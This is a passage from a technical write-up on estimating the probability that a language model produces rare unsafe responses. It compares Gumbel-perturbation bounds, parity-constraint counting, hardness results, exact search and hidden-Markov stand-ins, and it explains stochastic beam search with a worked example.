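of its true mean. The second term dominates for long responses, so the error grows like √(L/M).

For a 100-token response, the formula gives about 7,400 solves to keep the error within 1 nat with 95% confidence. This is pessimistic. A normal approximation for the single response above gives about 630 solves. Exact noise would need only about 7.

Orabona and colleagues used grids of 100 by 100 spins, where a spin is a variable with the value +1 or −1, and found that 10 solves estimated the average well. That looks much better than the formula, but an estimate that is accurate relative to a large grid's ln Z may be useless for a rare event. If one configuration dominates such a grid, the average of 10 solves has a standard error of about 41 nats. This is only about 0.1% of ln Z, which is roughly 40,000 with the strongest couplings in the experiment.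 The same error in ln P(B) would change the probability by a factor of 10¹⁷ or more.

### Lower bounds

Hazan and Jaakkola also give a lower bound, which multiplies the noise by an adjustable factor λ:

ln Z ≥ ln E exp( max over y of [ln w(y) + λ(γ₁(y₁) + … + γ_L(y_L))] ) − L·K(λ),

where K(λ) is the logarithm of the average of e^(λγ) for one Gumbel variable. The exponential of the largest score can't exceed the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. On average, that sum is Z multiplied by e^(L·K(λ)), so subtracting L·K(λ) leaves something no larger than ln Z. At λ = 0 the noise disappears and the bound is just the MAP value, the log-weight of the single best configuration. Larger values of λ can do better, but K(λ) grows too, and it becomes infinite at λ = 1.

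The paper reports that, on its test models, this bound was "qualitatively the same as the MAP value" and did worse than mean-field methods, which approximate a distribution with a simpler one whose variables are independent. It does not include those experiments.

The 2013 paper by Hazan and colleagues takes a different route and puts noise on only one group of positions. With noise on the first position alone, the average maximum equals

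ln Σ over y₁ of { max over the other positions of w(y) }.

This replaces each inner sum by its largest term, so the result can't exceed ln Z. For unsafe outputs, it adds up the probability of the most likely unsafe response that starts with each possible first token. In the earlier example with unsafe answers of probability 0.08 and 0.02, the bound on P(B) is exactly 0.10 if the two answers begin with different tokens, and 0.08 if both begin with "Sure".

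The bound depends on the choice of position, and nobody knows the best one in advance. Averaging the bounds over all positions gives another valid bound, which the paper simplifies into a single search with each position's noise divided by L. This simplification loosens the bound more than it may seem to, because the average of L noise terms is close to zero for long responses.

Balog and colleagues extend these lower bounds to the family of tricks that average other functions of the maximum. When the noise covers one fixed group of positions, the maximum is again exactly Gumbel, with a location equal to the logarithm of the partial sum above. All of these tricks then give the same bound, so the choice of trick affects only the sampling error.

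A third kind of lower bound needs one search, over a much larger model. Hazan and colleagues make many copies of each variable, give each copy its own noise, and average the scores over all combinations of copies. This averages out the noise inside the search. The result, minus ε per variable, is below ln Z with high probability. However, the number of copies the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. The enlarged model is also manageable only if the original score is a sum of small terms. If each term involves two neighbouring variables, for example, each term in the enlarged model does too. A language model's score for the last token depends on every earlier token, so the average would run over every combination of copies of all the tokens.

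### The spin-glass experiments

All of these methods were designed for models such as the spin glass, a standard test case from physics. In the experiments, the spins sit on a grid and each is either +1 or −1. A configuration's log-weight is the sum of a local-field term for each spin, which favours one of the two values, and a coupling term for each pair of neighbours, which favours either agreement or disagreement.

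Hazan and Jaakkola generated 10 by 10 grids of spins and averaged the absolute error in ln Z over 100 models. They drew the local fields between −0.1 and 0.1 for a weak signal and between −1 and 1 for a strong one. They varied the coupling strength separately, and used both attractive models, in which every coupling favours equal neighbouring spins, and mixed ones. For each upper bound they averaged 100 perturbed maxima, though 10 gave very similar results.

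They compared their methods with two forms of belief propagation, an algorithm that passes numerical messages between neighbouring variables until the messages stop changing. The standard form is exact on trees, but on a grid it can converge to a poor answer or fail to converge. The tree-reweighted form combines many trees within the grid to produce an upper bound on ln Z.

With strong local fields, the perturbation upper bound was closer to the true value than the tree-reweighted bound. A related approximation, which used one search over a copied model, was very accurate when the couplings were strong. In attractive models, a fast exact solver made both perturbation methods considerably faster than belief propagation. That solver doesn't apply to mixed models, so the copied-model approximation could not be used on them.

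The 2013 paper tested the lower bounds on 10 attractive models with strong local fields. The bound from one search over copies was the tightest at medium and high coupling. The test left out the allowance ε, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the result is a lower bound, though on average it was one. The bound based on an average of searches was much worse at low coupling, where many configurations matter, and surprisingly good at high coupling, where a few dominate.

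Hazan, Orabona and colleagues (2016), in *High Dimensional Inference with Random Maximum A-Posteriori Perturbations*, repeated the comparison on 100 models with signed errors, which show whether each bound lies on the correct side of the exact ln Z. The perturbation upper bound beat the tree-reweighted one at medium and high coupling. It was also clearly tighter on mixed models, but significantly slower there because each maximum was harder to find. For larger grids, up to 100 by 100, they estimated the running time of the restart sampler from the gap between the upper bound and a lower bound. The estimates suggest the time grows more slowly than exponentially.

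These are good results for grids with an efficient solver and a few dominant configurations. The probability of unsafe text may also be concentrated in a few responses, but it could equally be spread over a vast number of unlikely ones.

### What the upper bound gives on text

The upper bound is exact in two simple cases. If B contains a single response y, the noise on its tokens averages to zero and the bound is ln p(y). If the tokens are independent and B contains every combination of the allowed ones, the maximum can be taken separately at each position, as it was for the two switches with four settings. In the 2016 paper, Hazan and colleagues prove matching results for a version of the bound for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

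Text usually falls between these cases. Suppose B contains two equally likely responses of 100 tokens each, with different tokens at every position. Each response receives the sum of its own 100 Gumbel variables. The variance of that sum is 100 · π²/6 = 164.5, so its standard deviation is 12.83 nats, and its distribution is close to normal. For two independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, the larger one is on average σ/√π above the mean, which here is 7.24 nats. The correct increase for two equally likely responses is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The slack is therefore

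7.24 − 0.69 = 6.55 nats,

or 6.54 without the intermediate rounding, a factor of about 700 in P(B).

If the true probability is one in a million, the bound is about 7 in 10,000. This upper limit is valid and could be useful, but about 4,300 plain samples with no unsafe response would give a similar limit at 95% confidence. The restart sampler would need about 700 attempts for each unsafe response.

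The slack is still about 2.9 nats when one response is 100,000 times as likely as the other, even though the less likely response adds almost nothing to P(B). The difference between the two noise sums has a standard deviation of 18.1 nats, which is larger than the 11.5-nat difference in log-probability, so the less likely response often has the higher total.

This two-response calculation also describes a 10 by 10 spin glass with very strong attractive couplings. Only two configurations matter there, all +1 and all −1, and they differ at all 100 positions. With no local fields, the slack is again 6.5 nats. Strong fields typically make the log weights of the two configurations differ by about 11.5 nats, which lowers the slack to about 3 nats. This may be part of why the upper bound did well with strong fields.

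With more responses, the solver maximizes over more noise sums. Suppose B contains a million equally likely responses of 200 tokens, with unrelated wording. Since there are only 100,000 tokens, some responses must have the same token at the same position, but a typical pair shares so few that their noise sums are nearly independent. Each sum has a standard deviation of 1.2825 · √200 = 18.14 nats. The largest of a million independent normal variables is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, or about 88.2 nats. The correct increase is ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats, so the slack is about 74 nats, a factor of 10³².

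The normal approximation slightly underestimates the bound's slack, because even a sum of 200 Gumbel variables has a heavier upper tail than a normal variable. Correcting for this raises the slack to about 80 nats. The table gives the normal approximation for other lengths and numbers of responses.

| Tokens per response | Two responses | A thousand responses | A million responses |
|---|---|---|---|
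| 50 | 4.4 nats | 22 nats | 30 nats |
| 100 | 6.5 nats | 35 nats | 49 nats |
| 200 | 9.5 nats | 52 nats | 74 nats |
| 1,000 | 22 nats | 125 nats | 183 nats |

A slack of 74 nats makes the bound useless for a safety test. If the million responses have a total probability of one in a million, the upper bound on P(B) is about 10²⁶. Any probability is at most 1, so the perturbation bound would be informative only if P(B) were below about 10⁻³². More solves would not reduce the slack, because it is in the average itself.

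The slack is smaller for responses that share wording, because only the positions where they differ contribute to it. It is zero for two responses that differ in one token and about 0.7 nats for two that differ in four. However, shared tokens only count if they are at the same position. Adding one word near the start shifts every later token, so two texts that read almost the same can differ at nearly every position.

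Putting the noise on blocks of tokens would reduce the slack. With four blocks of 25 tokens, the slack for two 100-token responses that differ in every block would be about 0.7 nats instead of 6.5. But each block would need a separate noise variable for each of its 10¹²⁵ possible token sequences. Hazan and colleagues say in the 2016 paper that there is no straightforward way to tighten their bounds, unlike tree-reweighted bounds.

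### Lower bounds on text

On the same examples, the lower bounds, by contrast, give little more than the probability of the single most likely unsafe response, because dividing each position's noise by L removes nearly all of its effect. For the two 100-token responses, the averaged bound is 7.24/100 = 0.07 nats above the MAP value, while the correct increase is 0.69. For the million 200-token responses, it is about 0.4 nats above, while the correct increase is 13.8.

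With noise on the first token only, the bound is exact for the two responses, because their first tokens differ. For the million responses, the bound depends on how many different first tokens they have. If there are 1,000, the bound counts only 1,000 of the million responses and is 6.9 nats too low.

The bound with adjustable noise, which did so poorly on spin glasses, does best on the million unrelated responses. A slightly weaker form of it averages the maxima themselves instead of their exponentials, which is easier to estimate. Under the normal approximation, L·K(λ) is about 164.5λ² for 200 tokens, so the bound exceeds the MAP value by

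88.2λ − 164.5λ².

This is largest at λ = 0.27, where it equals 11.8 nats. The bound is then only 2 nats below the true value, a factor of about 7.

The result reverses if the million responses are variants of one text. Suppose 180 of the 200 tokens are the same in every response and each of the other 20 has two equally likely options, giving 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. The upper bound is exact because the 20 choices are independent. But the average of the largest noise sum is only 20 · ln 2 = 13.9 nats instead of 88.2, and the same form of the lower bound is at most 0.3 nats above the MAP value. So the upper bound works well for unsafe responses that are variations on a template, and this lower bound for ones that have little in common. A tester would not know beforehand which case applies, and a real unsafe set probably contains both kinds.

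All of these figures assume that a solver finds the true maximum every time. If a search returns a lower-scoring unsafe response instead, the average falls. A lower bound is then weaker but still valid, apart from sampling error. An upper bound may fall below the true value without any sign that it has.

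## Why a language model has no exact solver for the perturbed maximum

Hazan and Jaakkola had efficient solvers for their spin-glass experiments. They used graph cuts when all the couplings were attractive and a method based on linear programming when they were mixed. Later work on hard sums added integer programming, random parity constraints and nearest-neighbour search. All of these methods use structure in the scores to rule out many configurations at once, and a language model's scores lack that structure.

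### Graph cuts and linear programs need small factors

Graph cuts treat the spins as junctions in a network of pipes between a source and a drain. A cut divides the network in two, with spins on the source's side set to +1 and the rest to −1. With suitable pipe capacities, the total capacity of the severed pipes equals the amount by which the configuration's score falls short of a fixed upper bound. The cut with the smallest total capacity therefore gives the best configuration, and standard algorithms find it in polynomial time. However, the score must be a sum of terms with at most two spins each, and no pair may score higher when its spins differ than when they match, because such a pair would need a pipe with negative capacity. Per-position noise changes only the single-spin terms, so graph cuts still work after the noise is added.

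Linear programming also handles pairs of neighbouring spins that score higher when their values differ. *Optimization With Parity Constraints* (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard formulation, which has one yes-or-no variable for each spin and four for each pair of neighbours, one for every combination of values. A 10 by 10 grid needs 820 variables. The score is a weighted sum of these variables. If they may take fractional values, linear programming finds the optimum in polynomial time, and this optimum is an upper bound on the true maximum. An integer-programming solver then fixes some variables, solves the smaller problems and repeats until the upper bound meets the best configuration found.

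For a language model, the probability of the 100th token depends on all 100 tokens, so the linear program would need 10⁵⁰⁰ variables, one for every combination of 100 tokens. Writing the program down would take as long as listing every response.

### Random parity constraints

Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2013), in *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality*, replace Gumbel noise with random constraints. Their algorithm, WISH, represents each configuration as a string of n bits. A parity constraint picks a random subset of the bits and requires the number of ones among them to be even, or odd, with the choice made at random. Each constraint removes about half of the configurations, whatever their weights. After i constraints about one in 2ⁱ is left, so the heaviest survivor typically weighs about as much as the 2ⁱ-th heaviest configuration overall. WISH repeats this several times for each i, takes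 the median weight Mᵢ, and returns

M₀ + M₁ + 2M₂ + 4M₃ + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹Mₙ.

The result is within a factor of 16 of the true sum with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of searches grows only as n ln n · ln(1/δ). This error is at most 2.8 nats, which would be excellent for a rare unsafe output, given that the per-position upper bound can be 74 nats too high. The guarantee holds for any non-negative weights, so a tester could give every safe response a weight of zero.

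The guarantee assumes an "optimization oracle", a solver that always finds the heaviest configuration satisfying the constraints. Ermon and colleagues accept this assumption because computing the sum is #P-hard, and computer scientists believe #P-hard counting problems are much harder than NP-hard searches, which good solvers often handle in practice. But parity constraints can make an easy search hard. *Optimization With Parity Constraints*, also by Ermon and colleagues, shows that even approximating the constrained maximum within a constant factor is NP-hard, even if the variables don't interact. The proof uses the equivalent problem of decoding a corrupted message.

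In their largest test with a full guarantee, Ermon and colleagues used 642 processor cores with an eight-hour limit and solved every search for models of up to 60 binary variables. Every variable in these models interacted with every other, so the treewidth was as large as possible, but each factor involved only two variables. A response of 100 tokens at 17 bits per token has 1,700 binary variables. At 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives about nine million searches, each over a model whose factors no solver can break into small pieces.

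### Nearest-neighbour search needs a list

*Fast Amortized Inference and Learning in Log-linear Models* (Mussmann, Levy and Ermon, 2017) gives an algorithm that uses Gumbel noise to draw exact samples without drawing noise for every item. An item can have the highest total of log-weight and noise only if one of the two is large. The algorithm first draws noise for the √n heaviest of the n items. Any other item can have the highest total only if its noise exceeds a threshold, which is the best total so far minus the smallest log-weight among those √n items. The algorithm randomly draws the number of remaining items that pass this threshold, at most about √n on average, and picks that many at random. In experiments with about a million items, each query was 5 to 10 times as fast as checking the whole list.

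The algorithm finds the heaviest items quickly by using an index, which it builds in advance from a vector for each item. Building the index requires a list of the items, and Mussmann and colleagues explicitly rule out exponentially large sets. With 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses, even the √n heaviest would number 10²⁵⁰. The method does suit the last layer of a language model, which chooses one token from the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would examine about 316 of the most likely tokens and a similar number of others. This would make each token faster to sample, but a tester would still need as many responses.

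### Every token depends on the whole prefix

Finding the best response would be easy if each token depended only on the one before it. The Viterbi algorithm could then go through the positions from left to right and keep only the best-scoring prefix for each possible last token. It could discard the others because two prefixes with the same last token have the same continuations with the same scores. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 positions, this takes about 10¹² steps, which is feasible, and per-position noise doesn't make it slower.

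The same scheme can handle a simple judge. A judge that checks for a banned phrase only needs to track how much of the phrase has just appeared. The algorithm then keeps the best prefix for each combination of last token and amount of the phrase matched.

In a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, every next-token distribution depends on the whole prefix. Two prefixes that share their last 50 tokens can still have different continuations, so a search can't safely discard the one with the lower score, which may lead to the better response. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, explain that a simple constraint doesn't make the problem tractable unless the model also has a small summary of the prefix that determines everything that can follow. A neural judge causes the same problem, because it takes the whole response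 as input and the last sentence can change its verdict.

### What the hardness proofs assume

Pachet and Roy prove that no efficient algorithm can find the most likely response for every model, unless P = NP. They consider models with a short description and next-token probabilities that a program can compute exactly in polynomial time. Their proof starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. Deciding whether some assignment makes such a formula true is called SAT, and it is NP-complete.

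The model in the proof first emits m random bits, which stand for an assignment. If the assignment makes the formula true, the response ends there, with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If not, the model adds one of two extra symbols at random before ending, so each of these responses has half that probability. A method for finding the most likely response could therefore solve SAT.

The same model shows why P(B) is hard to compute. If the judge flags responses without an extra symbol, P(B) is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ, and counting them is #P-hard. The judge only checks the response's length, so all of the difficulty comes from the model. If the model instead emits m random bits and stops, and the judge flags those that satisfy the formula, P(B) is the same but the difficulty comes from the judge.

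Adding noise doesn't make the search easier. Whatever the noise, the response in B with the highest total is still in B, so a solver for the perturbed maximum would find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) had earlier studied whether a recurrent network gives any string a probability above a given value c. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and stores its memory in a fixed number of values, which it updates at each step. Their results cover networks with a single layer, rational weights, ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and a softmax output (which gives every token a positive probability).

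- For arbitrary networks of this kind, the question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case.
- If the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1, an algorithm can list strings until it finds one above c or until less than c of the probability is left. But the most likely string can be longer than any computable function of the network's size.
- If the string's length is also at most polynomial in the network's size, the question is NP-complete. The problem is also APX-hard, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best string unless P = NP.

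The case with limited length is the closest to a chatbot with a cap on response length. Chen and colleagues expect the problem to be just as hard for more complicated networks, but their proofs don't cover transformers.

A model that generated only unsafe responses, each with its correct probability p(y)/P(B), would avoid the search. Dividing p(y) by this probability for a single unsafe response would give P(B) exactly. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove a result that rules this out in general for autoregressive models, which generate text token by token like the language models considered here. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. Roughly, this means that NP-complete problems stay hard even with a polynomial amount of precomputed help for each input length, which corresponds to the trained parameters.

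Lin and colleagues give the example of the set of all strings that consist of a formula followed by an assignment that makes it true. Checking such a string is easy, but writing one from left to right requires solving the formula before writing the assignment. No autoregressive model with polynomial running time and size gives positive probability to exactly these strings, however much data and computation went into its training. They also construct a case in which such a model can't even approximate the next-token probabilities within a constant factor.

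*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a version closer to a safety test, assuming only that P ≠ NP. For some efficient model and some efficient yes-or-no test, no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly those responses of the first model that pass the test. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a similar example with prime numbers, assuming that factoring is hard. A program can easily write a large number followed by its two prime factors if it chooses the factors first, but a language model that writes the number first would have to factor it.

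All of these proofs concern the worst case, and a chatbot's unsafe responses may be much easier to search than the solutions of a formula designed to be difficult. The general search problem for graphical models is also NP-hard, yet solvers do well on many of them. But those solvers use the models' small factors to compute upper bounds, which can prove that a large group of candidates doesn't contain the best one. Nobody has an equivalent way to rule out large groups of unsafe responses for a transformer.

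### Exact search in machine translation

Exact search did work on transformers in one experiment. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, looked for the most likely German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so once their search had found one complete translation, it could discard every prefix that was already less likely than that translation. They got a good starting translation from beam search, the usual approximate method, which extends a fixed number of the best prefixes at each step.

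| Search method | Missed the most likely translation | Returned an empty translation | BLEU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 prefixes | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

BLEU measures the overlap with a human translation. Exact search scored so badly because the model's most likely output was an empty translation for more than half of the sentences. Keeping 100 prefixes instead of 10 made beam search ten times slower, and it still missed the most likely output for 53.6% of sentences. With a larger and better model, beam search missed it for 32.1% of sentences, and the most likely output was empty for 25.8%. These models are small by current standards, and chatbots may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a standard search can often miss the maximum and still produce output that looks good.

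The exact search was fast enough because the most likely translations were fairly probable. The probabilities of all prefixes of a given length sum to at most 1, so at most 1/q prefixes of that length can have probability q or more. If the most likely unsafe response has probability 10⁻³⁰, this limit is 10³⁰ prefixes for each length, and the search may have to visit a large share of them. When P(B) is spread over many unlikely responses, the search could take far longer than plain sampling.

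Stahlberg and Byrne encountered a mild form of this problem when they excluded very short translations. The remaining translations were less likely, so the search could discard fewer prefixes. They stopped any search that took longer than a day on one processor, and their comparisons at fixed lengths cover only 48.3% of the sentences. A search restricted to unsafe responses can also discard fewer prefixes, because the restriction excludes the likely refusals.

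Per-position noise makes the search harder still, because a token with a large noise value can raise a prefix's score. To discard a prefix safely, the search has to allow for the largest noise value at every remaining position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that value averages 11.5 nats, so the allowance for 100 positions is over 1,100 nats, and the search would have to keep almost every prefix until close to the end.

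When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring at least a quarter of the source sentence's length, many of the most likely translations were only slightly longer than this minimum. The most likely member of B might similarly be the shortest text that the judge flags, possibly by mistake. The lower bounds that stay close to the MAP value would then mostly measure the probability of this odd text.

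### Failed searches lower the estimate

A tester could still run an approximate search and treat its result as the perturbed maximum. If every search falls short by Δ nats, the estimate of P(B) is multiplied by e^(−Δ). A shortfall of 5 nats makes the estimate about 150 times too small.

If only some searches fail, the effect depends on the estimator. Suppose 10 searches out of 100 fall short of the true maximum by 10 nats each. The average of the maxima falls by 1 nat, which lowers the estimate based on it by a factor of 2.7. The Exponential trick instead averages the times e^(−V), and each failure multiplies one of these times by about 22,000, so its estimate falls by a factor of about 2,200.

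A search may also miss a whole region of B every time. If it finds only unsafe responses that begin with "Sure", but always finds the best of those, its maxima follow an exact Gumbel distribution for that smaller set. Suppose P(B) is one in a million and these responses account for 1% of it. The estimate would then be about 10⁻⁸, which is 100 times too low. The data would not reveal the error, because the maxima would have the same spread as those from an exact solver, and with 100 of them the 95% interval would extend only about 20% either side of the estimate.

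Lower bounds remain valid despite this kind of error. Ermon and colleagues prove that if WISH's searches stop early, its output divided by 16 is still below the true sum with high probability. In their tests on 10 by 10 grids with a 15-minute limit, the estimates were mostly accurate, but less so at some coupling strengths, probably because the hardest searches, those with about 50 parity constraints, affected the estimate most there. Beam search can also give valid lower bounds on P(B), since the unsafe responses it finds are in B.

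Without an exact solver, the upper bounds are no longer guaranteed. The slack in the per-position bound might be large enough to cover the error in the estimated maximum, but the tester can't check this without knowing the true maximum. WISH also needs an upper limit on each of its maxima to give an upper bound, so Ermon and colleagues used linear programming to get those limits.

Approximate solvers can do well when there is something to check them against. *Multicuts and Perturb & MAP for Probabilistic Graph Clustering* (Kappes, Swoboda and colleagues, 2016) uses perturbed maxima to estimate how likely two neighbouring parts of an image or network are to belong to different clusters. An exact integer-programming solver and faster approximate ones gave very similar results. The approximate solvers lose the exact solver's guarantee, but their error was negligible next to the error from using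 noise that takes less computation. Kappes and colleagues could establish this because they had the exact solver, and on graphs of up to ten nodes they could also list every clustering. Someone testing a language model has no exact solver and cannot list every output, so they cannot check an approximate solver in either of these ways.

### A tractable stand-in answers a different question

Another approach is to replace the language model with a simpler one that allows exact calculations, usually a hidden Markov model. This model moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and emits one token from each. The next token depends only on the current state, so the states provide the small summary that a transformer lacks.

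For a hidden Markov model, a program can add up the probabilities of all possible responses by working through the positions one at a time. With 1,000 hidden states and 100 positions, this takes about 100 million steps. If the judge checks for a list of banned phrases, the program can also track the judge's state and compute the exact probability that the model produces a banned phrase.

This calculation doesn't need Gumbel noise, and finding a maximum would be harder. A string's probability is a sum over all the hidden paths that could produce it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for probabilistic automata with this property, finding the most likely string is NP-complete even though computing the total probability is easy.

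*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) introduces GeLaTo, which uses a hidden Markov model to compute how likely each possible next token is to lead to a text that satisfies a condition, such as containing certain words. These probabilities guide the language model's choices so that every output satisfies the condition. A later system, Ctrl-G, extends this to any condition that a finite automaton can check. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) points out that safety has no such simple definition, because it depends on the meaning of the whole text. TRACE therefore uses a hidden Markov model to estimate how likely a continuation is to have a property such as being safe.

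The exact P(B) computed from the hidden Markov model may be very different from the language model's P(B). The usual tests of fit can't rule this out, because they measure average agreement, which rare responses hardly affect. For example, *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) fits an improved hidden Markov model to GPT-2 Large, an older language model, and tests how well the two agree on the likelihood of continuations.

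Suppose a language model's P(B) is 10⁻⁶, and the stand-in gives 10⁻¹² but otherwise matches the language model. Its average log-likelihood on the language model's responses would be only about 0.000013 nats lower than a perfect copy's. A stand-in that overestimated P(B) by a factor of 1,000 would lose about 0.001 nats. The much larger errors of any real hidden Markov model would hide differences this small.

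To learn the correct unsafe probability, a stand-in must be trained on as many of the language model's responses as plain sampling would need to measure it. A stand-in is more useful as a guide to where unsafe responses are likely to be, provided that the final estimate uses the language model's own probabilities.

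## Gumbel noise on the token tree: sampling responses without replacement

Exact, independent Gumbel noise is computationally feasible for a language model if the search covers all responses, not just the unsafe ones. A program can draw the largest value first and fill in the others only where it needs them. This lets the program sample distinct responses from the model, which a tester can use to compute an unbiased estimate of P(B). For rare unsafe outputs, however, this estimate is usually little better than one from plain sampling.

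### Drawing the noise from the top down

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds a token, and each leaf is a complete response. Every leaf has a total, which is its log-probability plus its own Gumbel variable. The total of a prefix is the largest total among the leaves below it. By the Gumbel-max identity, the prefix's total is also a Gumbel variable, and its location is the logarithm of the summed probability of those leaves. In a language model that sum is the probability of the prefix, which the model has already computed. The program can therefore compute the distribution of a prefix's total before generating any response below it.

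Maddison and colleagues use this property to draw the noise from the top down. The root's total is a Gumbel variable with location ln 1 = 0. One of the root's children must have the same total as the root, and the others must have lower ones. Kool and colleagues give a short formula that satisfies this condition. For each child, the program draws an independent Gumbel variable g with location ln p(child). If z is the largest of these draws and v is the parent's total, the child's total is

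v(child) = −ln( e^(−v) − e^(−z) + e^(−g) ).

The child with the largest draw gets exactly v. The formula is simpler in terms of the arrival times e^(−v) from the exponential race:

child's time = parent's time + (child's own draw − earliest draw among the siblings).

The program draws an exponential time for each child, then shifts all the times by the same amount so that the earliest matches the parent's time. This works because exponential waiting times are memoryless, which means that once the first child has arrived, the remaining wait for the others doesn't depend on how long the first one took.

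Repeating the step down to the leaves gives every response an independent Gumbel variable, with the same distribution as if the program had drawn them all directly. A token gets a new random number after each distinct prefix, unlike with per-position noise.

For a two-level example, suppose the first token is "I" with probability 0.9 or "Sure" with probability 0.1, and treat everything after it as one more token. "I" leads to "can't" 80% of the time and "won't" 20%. "Sure" leads to a short unsafe answer 80% of the time and a long unsafe answer 20%, so P(B) is 0.10. The table shows one round in which the root's time is 0.693.

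| Prefix or response | Probability | Own draw | Time after the shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.90 | 1.018 | 0.693 | 0.367 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 | 2.231 | 1.906 | −0.645 |
| "I can't" | 0.72 | 1.672 | 0.693 | 0.367 |
| "I won't" | 0.18 | 2.838 | 1.859 | −0.620 |
| "Sure", short answer | 0.08 | 20.118 | 4.191 | −1.433 |
| "Sure", long answer | 0.02 | 17.834 | 1.906 | −0.645 |

At the first level, "I" has the earlier draw, so it takes the root's time of 0.693, and "Sure" follows 1.213 later, at 1.906. Below "Sure", the long answer has the earlier draw even though it is less likely, so it takes its parent's time of 1.906, and the short answer follows 2.284 later.

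### Stochastic beam search

The leaf with the highest total is an ordinary sample from the model. The leaf with the second-highest total is a sample from the remaining responses, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, and so on. The k leaves with the highest totals are therefore k different responses, drawn without replacement. In the example, the top two are "I can't" and "I won't".

Stochastic beam search, which Kool and colleagues introduced in 2019, finds these k leaves without building the whole tree. It works through the tree level by level, and at each level it keeps only the k unfinished prefixes or finished responses with the highest totals. It always finds the k highest totals, whereas ordinary beam search often misses the most likely output.

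To see why, let c be the k-th highest total at some level. Each of the k prefixes the algorithm keeps has a leaf below it with the same total as the prefix. These leaves are all different, so at least k leaves have totals of c or more. Every leaf below a discarded prefix has a total lower than c, so none is among the k highest.

The argument depends on knowing the maximum below each prefix in advance. Ordinary beam search uses only the prefix's own log-probability, which may be far above that of its best completion. Stochastic beam search first draws the prefix's total, then draws the noise below it so that the maximum total there equals the prefix's.

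Kool and colleagues point out a flaw in a simpler way to randomise beam search, which is to sample k prefixes afresh at each level. An unlikely prefix would have to survive a new draw at every step, so it would reach the end much less often than its probability implies. In a safety test, unsafe responses with an unlikely opening would therefore look even rarer than they are.

The algorithm runs the model on at most k prefixes per level, about as many as plain sampling needs for k responses. Each run uses one random number per token in the vocabulary. For 1,000 responses of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 10¹⁰ random numbers, compared with 10⁵⁰⁰ for drawing noise for every possible response.

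*Ancestral Gumbel-Top-k Sampling for Sampling Without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) describes a version that needs fewer model runs. It repeatedly extends the unfinished prefix with the highest total, and outputs a complete response as soon as that response has the highest total remaining. In the example, it finds "I can't" and "I won't" after running the model only on the empty prefix and on "I", because "I won't" has a higher total than "Sure". Stochastic beam search with k = 2 would also run the model on "Sure".

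On small random models with ten yes-or-no variables, this best-first version took about 300 model runs to produce 100 distinct samples. Stochastic beam search took 10 rounds on 100 parallel processors, which is equivalent to 1,000 model runs when idle processors are counted. Kool and colleagues expect a smaller difference in real applications.

The best-first version is closely related to Maddison and colleagues' A\* sampling, with prefixes as the regions. *Direct Policy Gradients* (2019) applies the same top-down construction to sequences of actions in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. It adds one action at a time because each new action requires interacting with the environment.

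### Sampling one response at a time

*Incremental Sampling Without Replacement for Sequence Models* (Shi, Bieber and Sutton, 2020) describes a program that produces the same kind of sample without Gumbel noise. The program stores the part of the tree it has visited and records how much probability remains unsampled under each prefix. After each response is drawn, the program subtracts its probability from every prefix along that response's path. In the example, drawing "I can't" leaves 0.18 under "I" and 0.10 under "Sure", so the next response starts with "Sure" with probability 0.10/0.28, or 36%.

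This sampler can stop at any time, such as when it finds the first response of the wanted kind. Shi and colleagues used a batched version to search for programs that pass a set of tests. On one test set, 47 distinct samples per problem solved as many problems as 100 ordinary samples, and on another, 66 distinct samples were needed to match 100 ordinary ones.

Searching for an unsafe response differs from searching for a correct program in two ways. A correct program is often among the model's more likely outputs, whereas an unsafe answer from a well-trained chatbot isn't. Shi and colleagues also chose the best temperature for each method, which was 0.4 for distinct samples and 0.8 for ordinary ones, but someone estimating P(B) can't lower the temperature without changing P(B).

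### A weighted estimate from distinct responses

The share of unsafe responses in a sample without replacement is a biased estimate of P(B), because likely responses can appear only once. The correction is to divide each response's probability by its chance of getting into the sample. Kool and colleagues use the (k+1)-th highest total as a threshold, κ, and define τ = e^(−κ), which is the arrival time of the (k+1)-th response. A response with probability p arrives before time τ with probability

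q = 1 − e^(−pτ).

The estimate of P(B) is the sum of p/q over the unsafe responses in the sample.

The estimate is unbiased even though the threshold depends on the sample. The proof treats one response at a time, with the noise on all the others held fixed. Let κ′ be the k-th highest total among the others. The response enters the sample only if its own total exceeds κ′, in which case κ = κ′. It therefore contributes p/q with probability q and 0 otherwise, where q is computed at κ′. Its average contribution is p, and summing over B gives P(B).

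In the example with k = 3, the sample contains every response except the short unsafe answer, which sets the threshold at τ = 4.191. The long unsafe answer has p = 0.02 and q = 0.080, so the estimate of P(B) is 0.249, while the true value is 0.10. An error of this size isn't surprising with three responses.

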